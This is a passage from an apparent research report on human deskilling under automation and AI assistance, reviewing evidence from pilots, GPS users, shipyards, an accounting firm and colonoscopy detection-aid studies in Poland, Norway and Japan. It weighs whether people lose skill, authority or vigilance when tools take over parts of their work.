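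Pachidi and colleagues explain the outcome by a change in the sales department's "regime of knowing", which guides what an organization considers worth knowing, how its people should find it out, and who has the authority to decide such things. The department moved from valuing a deep understanding of customers through personal contact to relying on predictions from large datasets. An account manager could still report that a customer was unhappy, but the report now counted for less than a prediction.

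*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) describes a telecoms sales department where account managers and data scientists disagreed about what information mattered and how it should inform decisions. They never managed to combine their approaches. That seems a missed opportunity, since a model could have identified customers whose usage had changed and an account manager could have found out why.

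*Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026), an editorial in the journal *Strategic Organization*, generalises from such conflicts. It proposes that scholars see organizations as arenas in which epistemic regimes struggle over what counts as credible evidence, who may interpret it and how people should justify decisions. AI adds a regime in which claims rest on patterns in data, whereas professionals have relied on training and experience. This view is useful for describing who wins such a struggle, but it gives no way to judge whether they deserved to win. The telecoms managers had no real evidence that the model worked better than personal contact, but the study does not show that it worked worse, and some of the lunches may not have been worth the money.

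### Losing authority and losing skill

In the telecoms case, the account managers could probably read a customer as well as ever on the day they lost their jobs, but management no longer acted on what they knew. The case reports no measure of their skill before or after the model arrived, so it is not evidence that AI erodes expertise. They also seem to have made little use of the model, so its fluent answers could hardly have stopped them from noticing things.

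The reverse can also happen, when someone loses skill but keeps their authority. A senior consultant may rely on AI for years until her judgement is poor, while her colleagues still trust her because of her reputation. This is arguably more dangerous for a firm than what happened at the telecoms company, because nobody has a reason to look for the problem.

To find out whether its account managers had lost skill or only authority, a firm could ask them to predict, without the model, which customers would leave in the next six months. If their predictions were as good as before but no longer affected any decision, they would have lost only authority. If the predictions had become worse, they would have lost skill, whether or not they still influenced decisions. Management could restore their authority by listening to them again, but they could regain the skill only by practising it.

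A loss of authority can nonetheless lead to a loss of skill. Pachidi and Huysman (2018) explain how in *Organizational intelligence in the digital age*, using a cycle that the organizational theorists James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1975. Individuals' beliefs shape their actions, which shape what the organization does. Customers and competitors respond, and individuals revise their beliefs. The cycle breaks if people learn something but their role prevents them from acting on it.

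Pachidi and Huysman illustrate this with a telecoms sales department, which is an example rather than data. If the company expects account managers to act only on what the analysis recommends, they cannot try out their own hunches. In Dewey's terms, they have a hypothesis but no trial, so they never find out whether they were right. Over time, they stop learning from direct experience. Redundancies add to the loss, because the people who knew the customers leave and newcomers can no longer learn by accompanying them to lunch.

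### The case that AI widens interpretation

The same cycle can also break in ways that data analysis might repair. In another of Pachidi and Huysman's examples, an account manager realises that one of the company's packages doesn't suit most customers, but she is too junior to persuade the marketing department. Supporting figures could give her view the authority it lacks. Analysis can also show her patterns across hundreds of customers whom she would never meet.

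Generative AI may go further and suggest interpretations of a situation that the people involved would not have thought of. An article from the University of Auckland gives the example of a team that asks AI to simulate how various stakeholders would see a policy it is developing. With careful prompts, the AI can offer perspectives the team lacks and make its members consider an unfamiliar framing, at least briefly. In Dewey's terms, the AI would then create a felt difficulty where the team had none. The article acknowledges that the result depends on the prompt and the model's training data, so a simulated tenant or patient may differ considerably from a real one.

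Varone and colleagues also accept that experts can use AI to widen the range of cues they consider. Much therefore depends on when people consult it. A manager who writes down her own explanation before asking AI for five others still forms a hypothesis herself, and can then compare it with the alternatives. If she asks first, she may find it hard to think of anything the AI did not mention.

Even if AI broadens what each person considers, it could narrow what the organization considers. Suppose ten managers each think of three explanations for falling sales, with 18 different ones between them. If they all consult the same AI model and each receives the same five, every manager has more explanations, but the organization has 13 fewer. Real models vary their answers, and managers ask different questions, so the overlap would be smaller. Still, the customer-support agents did write more similar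 messages once they had an AI assistant. That suited a company that wanted good practice to spread, but an organization facing an unfamiliar problem has more use for people who interpret it in different ways.

Few field studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether AI narrows or widens interpretation at work, and most recent research is theoretical or relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour. One of the more detailed studies, *The human side of generative artificial intelligence in business* (2026), used interviews, focus groups and digital diaries to follow strategy consultants who used generative AI to help rethink clients' business models. The consultants deliberately decided which tasks should involve AI, and their choices reflected concerns about trust, skills, the value they added and what to tell clients. This suggests that some professionals do not simply accept what AI offers.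 But consultants who keep a diary about their use of AI may think about it more than most people do, and a diary cannot show whether they considered more explanations than they would have without AI, or whether they could still come up with good ones alone.

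## How quickly do people and organizations lose skills they stop using?

Nobody tested the skill of the telecoms account managers, but researchers have tested airline pilots, who leave most of the flying to the autopilot but have to take over if it fails. In a simulator, researchers can switch off the automation and record how far the aircraft strays from its intended path.

### Bainbridge's ironies

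In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators might struggle when they take over from an automated system. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. Operators used to keep up their skills by running the plant, and automation takes that practice away. But they usually have to take over because the plant is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than running it on an ordinary day.

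Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched a plant for years may control it like a novice. An experienced operator raises a temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The out-of-practice operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings on the display come from a fault or from his own corrections.

Bainbridge expected thinking skills to fade too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Those later operators face what this report earlier called failure to acquire, rather than the deskilling that former manual operators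 face.

Operators who take over from automation can also make mistakes without having lost any skill. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once lacks that knowledge, however skilled he is. A fair test of skill therefore has to give people time to learn the current situation.

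Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She supported her argument with scattered studies and did not estimate how fast skill declines.

### Flying without the autopilot

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator (main results published in Ebbatson et al., 2010). After time to get used to the aircraft, the pilots flew on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows what control movements to make). They followed radio beams down towards a runway, found the cloud too low to land, and climbed away.

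Examiners judged 78 per cent of the pilots to have desirable handling skills and the rest to be tolerable but noticeably weaker. Total flying hours did not predict performance, but the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month, three on average, predicted it better. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held a steadier airspeed as they descended. The correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation that remained after allowing for total hours.

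This correlation comes from 46 pilots and is one of many that Ebbatson calculated. His 74 measures covered how closely pilots held their path and speed and how they moved the controls. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of them, compared with about four expected by chance. In all 12, pilots with more practice made smaller errors or moved the controls more gently, so the relationship is probably real even if some of the individual results are flukes.

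It is less clear that practice caused the better flying. Pilots can partly choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those already good at flying by hand may do so more often. Ebbatson acknowledged that pilots' attitudes to manual flying may affect how much of it they do.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann largely avoided this problem by comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots, whose schedules give them very different numbers of landings. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, so the sample did not consist of volunteers confident of doing well. A later paper on the same pilots, *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), gives the averages for the four groups.

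| Group | Pilots | Age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24 |

Each pilot spent ten minutes flying an approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain, without autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than the short-haul pilots. Comparing the groups helps to separate the effect of recent practice from those of age and training, because the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains and had left flight school more recently. They should have had the advantage if time since training mattered most, but whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of performance.

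An earlier report from the same research group, probably on some of the same pilots, compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*). Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers strayed beyond the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large. However, the captains were about 20 years older, and their recent simulator training had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Both differences probably made the gap larger than the difference in recent landings alone would have.

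The long-haul pilots also flew a different aircraft, the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both aircraft are highly automated, so the comparison shows what happens to pilots who rarely land, not to pilots who use an autopilot instead of flying by hand. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, described by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of automation. It found that pilots used to more automation strayed further when they flew by hand than pilots used to less.

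### Thinking without the flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both the handling skills and the thinking that manual flight requires. Their 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for U.S. airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' handling was mostly sound, although only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. With both off during arrival at the airport, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With the automation on, they missed 4 speeds and 1 altitude, a difference that could be due to chance. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they made more speed errors with the flight director on (12 out of 32) than with it off (2 out of 32).

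Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart, without the computer that normally stores the route and moves from one leg to the next. None had practised this recently. Only one made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. The serious errors came when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it.

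Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then caused three faults. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In the hardest case, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning that the wings are about to lose lift, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more.

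These pilots could still notice that something was odd, but they did badly at the next part of sensemaking, working out what the oddity meant and checking that interpretation. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar faults.

Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots had stopped following the flight in their heads while the computer navigated. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more of the low-speed warnings (0.76). Watching the automation closely may preserve some skill, but a simpler explanation is that some people are less attentive than others, with or without automation. A study of 16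 pilots is too small to tell which is right.

The study has no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. Some of the errors, especially on the airspeed fault, may therefore reflect how hard the tasks were rather than skill loss. In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

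### Is bodily skill the fragile kind?

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying skills largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found that they erode. Much of the conflict comes from how they measured those skills. Casner and colleagues counted errors only when the pilot was more than 10 knots off speed, was more than 300 feet off altitude, or had strayed far enough off course for the needle to reach the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far the aircraft was from the ideal path throughout the approach. A pilot whose flying had become twice as wobbly could therefore pass all of Casner's tests and still do badly on Haslbeck and Hoermann's measure.

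Both results can be true, because pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to lose precision well before they lose the ability to fly. That loss of precision can still matter, since a quarter of the long-haul captains in the earlier report exceeded the licence limits.

These studies give little support to the intuitive belief that bodily skills need constant practice while what people know in their heads stays once learned. The pilots' manual control became less exact, but their thinking failed in ways that took them to the wrong place or the wrong altitude. No common scale exists for comparing these two kinds of error, so we can't conclude that thinking skills always decay faster. But an organization that worries only about its people's manual skills is probably focusing on the wrong skills.

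The navigation errors also count against relying on codification to protect a skill. The pilots had the printed procedure in front of them but lacked the habit of turning to it at the right moment and acting on it, much as Ryle's weak chess player could recite every maxim without seeing which one applied.

How quickly people lose a skill may depend more on whether it is continuous or made of separate steps than on whether it involves the body. A pilot holding a glide path gets constant feedback, and each movement leads into the next. Navigation consists of separate steps, and the pilot can't tell from the feel of the aircraft that a step is due. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a bodily skill made of separate steps, or a mental one with constant feedback.

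Drivers who use satellite navigation have given up a similar mental task. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments that they had to navigate without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. People with a poor sense of direction may just be more likely to use GPS, although the heavier users did not report this as their reason.

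Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Testing the same people twice is an advantage over most of the pilot studies. But with only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers could produce or hide a correlation. The researchers also didn't assign drivers to use GPS or do without it, so something else, such as driving to unfamiliar places more often, might explain both the GPS use and the decline.

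### The forgetting equation

Economists usually study how organizations forget by looking at output. They expect a factory to need fewer hours of work for each ship or aircraft as it builds more of them, and they ask whether the gain survives when production slows. A simple equation describes the factory's stock of experience:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the experience available at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units the factory built in the previous month, and λ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost, and K is the total number of units built so far. If λ is less than 1, a unit built last month counts for more than one built last year.

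Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated a monthly λ of about 0.75 for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped work with experience worth 100 ships would have 75 left after one month, 56 after two, 42 after three, and about 3 after a year (100 × 0.75¹²).

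Forgetting at this rate also limits how much experience a yard can accumulate even if it never stops building. If it builds ten ships a month and loses 25% of its accumulated experience each month, K levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 40 ships, because the monthly loss then equals the ten ships' worth of experience gained.

A yard that loses 97 per cent of K loses a smaller share of its productivity, because workers learn the most from the early ships. A common rule of thumb is that the labour needed for each unit falls by 20 per cent whenever experience doubles. A fall in K from 100 to 3 undoes about five doublings, so the yard could still build ships when it reopened, but each would need roughly three times as much labour.

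Thompson (2007) re-examined the same shipbuilding programme in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found a much lower rate of forgetting. Benkard (2000) also estimated a much lower rate in *Learning and Forgetting*, which studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first but rose again when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, which a model without forgetting cannot easily explain. His estimate implies a monthly λ of about 0.96. The last row of the table uses the same 20 per cent rule.

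| | Shipyards (Argote and colleagues) | Aircraft (Benkard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of experience retained each month | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Time to lose half | 2.4 months | 17 months |
| Share left after a year without production | 3% | 61% |
| Labour per unit on restarting | About 3 times as much | About 17% more |

The gap is large partly because small differences in a monthly rate compound over a year, and partly because economists can't observe K, so they choose the value of λ that best fits the record of output and labour. If a yard changes its design, installs new equipment or takes on more difficult ships, its old experience becomes less useful, and this can appear in the estimate as forgetting. Thompson's result suggests that the 3 per cent figure is a poor guide even to the shipyards, let alone to other organizations.

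The equation also doesn't show where the experience was. Argote and colleagues did not find that staff turnover explained the losses in the shipyards, though it seems a likely cause. Experience could also have been in the layout of the yard, or in how crews coordinated their work. Where it was would matter a great deal for the nuclear weapons laboratories, which stopped testing but kept many of their designers and records.

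Applying the equation to automation requires one change. When software takes over a task, output continues, so q stays high and the organization appears to gain experience every month. Its people gain experience only from the share of the work they still do themselves. If that share is h, the equation for their experience becomes

K(t) = λK(t−1) + h × q(t−1)

With h close to zero, people forget as if production had stopped, although customers notice no difference. Even at Benkard's slower rate, only about 3 per cent of the original experience would remain after seven years, which is how long one accounting firm relied on its software. This figure is only an illustration, because a rate from an aircraft factory may not fit office work.

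### The accounting firm

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does accounting for other companies, including accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, vehicles and machinery.

A company that buys a van for €40,000 spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. In this country, the rules for company accounts and for tax often conflict, so the accounts might show a cost of €8,000 for the year and the tax return €10,000. Someone has to track differences like this for every asset over many years, because a mismatch that builds up is hard to trace to its source. The law and the tax agency give little practical guidance, so accountants learn much of this by doing it.

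Until 2008 the firm's accountants did most of this work by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures, tracked the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax agency's own form. The program also suggested answers to questions the agency might ask, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed.

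The program worked almost perfectly, and the accountants had several ways to keep up their skill. It could display the logic behind its calculations, and its maker offered training. The firm also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others the material. But the accountants rarely looked at the program's explanations. One recalled that she often stopped listening during the internal training. Another pasted the program's suggested answers into her replies to the tax agency. The accountants sent reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

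In 2015 senior managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computer systems. The new system had no fixed-asset functions, and the managers did not realise how much the accountants had come to depend on the old program. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the key user, who was unhappy with the decision, soon left.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant said they had hardly known anyone needed to do it. When the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the differences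 and correct the tax reports.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a self-reinforcing loop. The work is burdensome, so accountants leave it to the software. The software is reliable, so they grow complacent and stop tracking what happens to the figures, updating their knowledge of the rules, and checking the results. Their skill declines, but nobody notices because the reports are still correct. Doing the task by hand would now be even more burdensome, which gives them more reason to leave it to the software.

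Managers get caught in a similar loop. Because the software makes the unit more efficient and they have no errors to worry about, they see no reason to insist on training or to test anyone's skill. Managers at this firm encouraged the accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, which left the accountants even freer to stop paying attention.

The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from interviews. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues spoke to 13 people at the firm, some of them several times, and to three outsiders. They began in November 2016, after the program was gone, so they could not test anyone's skill before or during the seven years. People who have just been through an embarrassing failure may exaggerate how careless they had been. The researchers later showed the model to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant, but their response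 does not test whether complacency caused the loss of skill.

The case also combines all three kinds of loss. Sue (the names are pseudonyms) had joined the firm years before the program arrived and knew fixed assets more deeply than her newer colleagues, so her difficulties look like deskilling. Amy and Mary joined around the time the program arrived and knew the standard cases but had never mastered the finer points, so their difficulties mostly reflect a failure to acquire skills. When the key user left, the unit lost the one person whose job was to know the rules for everyone. The study cannot show how much each kind of loss contributed, or whether the skills faded in the first year or the seventh.

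The accountants did regain their skills. They opened old client files in an offline copy of the program and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had calculated the figures, which was enough to solve some fairly simple cases. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the program.

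This case is close to the earlier thought experiment about a firm that keeps its records but loses its practitioners, except that most of the accountants were still there. The records helped, as the representational view would predict. But the accountants also needed worked cases and practice, and they needed people who still understood the method to deal with the errors that had already reached clients.

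The firm continued to pursue automation by trying to add some fixed-asset functions to the new system, but it expected each team to know the work well enough to manage without constant help from its leader. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI*, reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right, since the program saved the accountants work for seven years, but neither source compares the value of that time with the cost of the errors and retraining.

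## Do experienced professionals get worse when they work with AI?

The accountants had left nearly all of a task to software for seven years, and nobody had measured how well they did it before then. Many professionals who use AI still do much of the task themselves, and hospitals routinely record how well doctors perform colonoscopies. Researchers have used those records to look for skill loss among experienced doctors, with conflicting results.

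In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while searching the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. Large adenomas are easy to see, but others are flat, only a few millimetres across or half hidden by a fold. Much of what makes an experienced doctor stop and look again would be hard to put in a manual. An AI detection aid analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

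The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate:

detection rate = examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma ÷ all examinations

Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't count further adenomas in the same patient, and it depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study described next, doctors found adenomas in 15 per cent of patients under 60 and 36 per cent of older ones.

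### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced a detection aid in late 2021. The same doctors then worked with the aid on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the aid arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

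The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the centres also became busier after they introduced the aid. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with the aid. The real increase was larger, because the second figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the aid. In the Science Media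 Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that heavier workloads could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

A doctor in a hurry would probably withdraw the tube faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. She also suspects that the patients in the two periods differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them, and people who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Comparing these centres with others that had the same suspension but no detection aid would have dealt with most of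 these problems.

Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which AI aids raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the rate with the aid should have been above the original 28.4 per cent, but it was 25.3. Something may have lowered detection whether or not the aid was on. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would do that, but so would doctors becoming less attentive in general.

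Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that many trials may exaggerate the aid's benefit. These trials compare assisted with unassisted examinations by doctors who do both, and using the aid may make those doctors worse without it. In Poland, the aid seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both rates were below the doctors' original rate. Zhou replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used such an aid.

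The study's other outcomes are weaker evidence against skill loss than some critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, notes that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The result narrowly missed significance because the measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the data could not have ruled out a change of nearly half in either direction.

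### The Norwegian and Japanese studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without an AI detection aid, then with one, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the study, and seven were less experienced, with 100 to 1,000 each. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the national register records this without waiting for laboratory results.

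| | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while the aid was on, but it made no significant difference for the experienced doctors. After the aid was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

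The less experienced doctors probably did not learn anything from the aid, despite the 36.3 per cent in the last column. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, and the four who did most of them had found more polyps from the start. The apparent gain almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for who did the examinations. The researchers had expected the improvement to persist, so the result is evidence against learning as well as against skill loss.

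In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed a detection aid in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023, half with the aid and half without, and matched the two groups so that their patients were similar. None of the doctors were novices, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53.

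The researchers tracked each group's successes and failures against a target to see whether performance was rising or falling over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the aid arrived got better at unassisted examinations over the three years, while those who had started below 25 per cent stayed about the same. An earlier conference report on the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives overall detection rates of 40.5 per cent with the aid and 32.4 per cent without it.

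*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, overstates the result when it calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. The study had no comparison group that never used the aid, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. The stronger doctors might have improved even more without the aid. The editorial notes that the study covered a single hospital and that the team included developers of the aid. It also misreports the Polish study, saying the fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was experienced.

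The Japanese results also led to an argument about whether the aid distracts doctors from serious disease. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that invasive cancers made up 1.8 per cent of findings without the aid and 0.7 per cent with it, and that high-grade adenomas were also more common without it. They suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

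*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to miss them with or without an aid. The more likely explanation is that the patients differed in some way the matching missed. The counts in the reply also suggest that the percentages are shares of all lesions found, and those shares would fall whenever an aid adds small lesions to the total. Doctors found nearly as many high-grade adenomas with the aid (72) as without it (79), but only about half as many cancers (16 compared with 31). This dispute is about how doctors perform while the aid is on, so it doesn't show whether they lose skill.

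### How far do the studies really disagree?

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the aid's removal were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The study found no significant loss, but its data are compatible with a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, the rate implied by the interval's lower limit.

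The corresponding Polish figure is 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A true value of 0.8 would fit both studies. It would mean a drop in adenoma detection from about 28 to 24 per cent, so four more patients in every 100 would go home with an undetected adenoma. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian count includes polyps that are not adenomas and leaves out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss.

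Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference is real and comes from timing. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If doctors relax because the aid usually catches what they miss, the effect might fade once they stop using it permanently. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between assisted and unassisted examinations, for three years, and their unassisted performance did not decline, so alternation alone can't explain the Polish result.

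Reliance on the aid may also have differed. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it and used it little. If so, losing it would have had little effect on those doctors, and the result would be weaker evidence about doctors who depend on an aid.

All three studies also included few doctors. Of the six experienced doctors in Norway, three had higher rates after the aid was removed than before, and three had lower rates. In Poland, much of the fall came from five women, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall when measured again, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

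### Lost skill or lower vigilance

If the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real and the aid caused it, the doctors might have become less able to recognise adenomas, or they might have recognised them as well as ever but searched less carefully. Patients are worse off either way, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice to get it back, while one who is searching less carefully may only need a reminder that the aid is off.

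Lower vigilance seems more likely than a loss of skill. The analysed data include 734 examinations with the aid, or about 39 per doctor. It would be surprising if so few had damaged a skill that each doctor had built over more than 2,000 examinations, especially since the doctors kept practising without the aid on other days. The experienced Norwegian doctors did about 180 assisted examinations each, and their rate barely changed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

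Effort can drop quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of 354 people had an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems. After the researchers removed it without warning, those people gave up sooner and did worse than people who had worked alone throughout. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in one session, although those who let the assistant do the problems also missed some practice.

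Eye movements offer more direct evidence about colonoscopy. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which several of these papers cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when a detection aid was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in one of the letters about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the aid's signal instead of searching systematically, and worry that trainees will never learn to search well. But the experiment recorded what doctors do with the aid on, and it is still unknown whether the change carries over to days when it is off.

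In another of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less gloomy account, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably detects polyps, doctors practise detection less and put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. The idea is reasonable, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, because nobody measured whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

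A trial could distinguish lost skill from reduced vigilance by having doctors search recorded examinations without the aid, with plenty of time and a reward for every adenoma they find. Doctors who had only become less vigilant should do as well as they did before the aid arrived, while those who had lost skill would do worse. The researchers could then compare those scores with the same doctors' results in ordinary unassisted work.

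### Other professions

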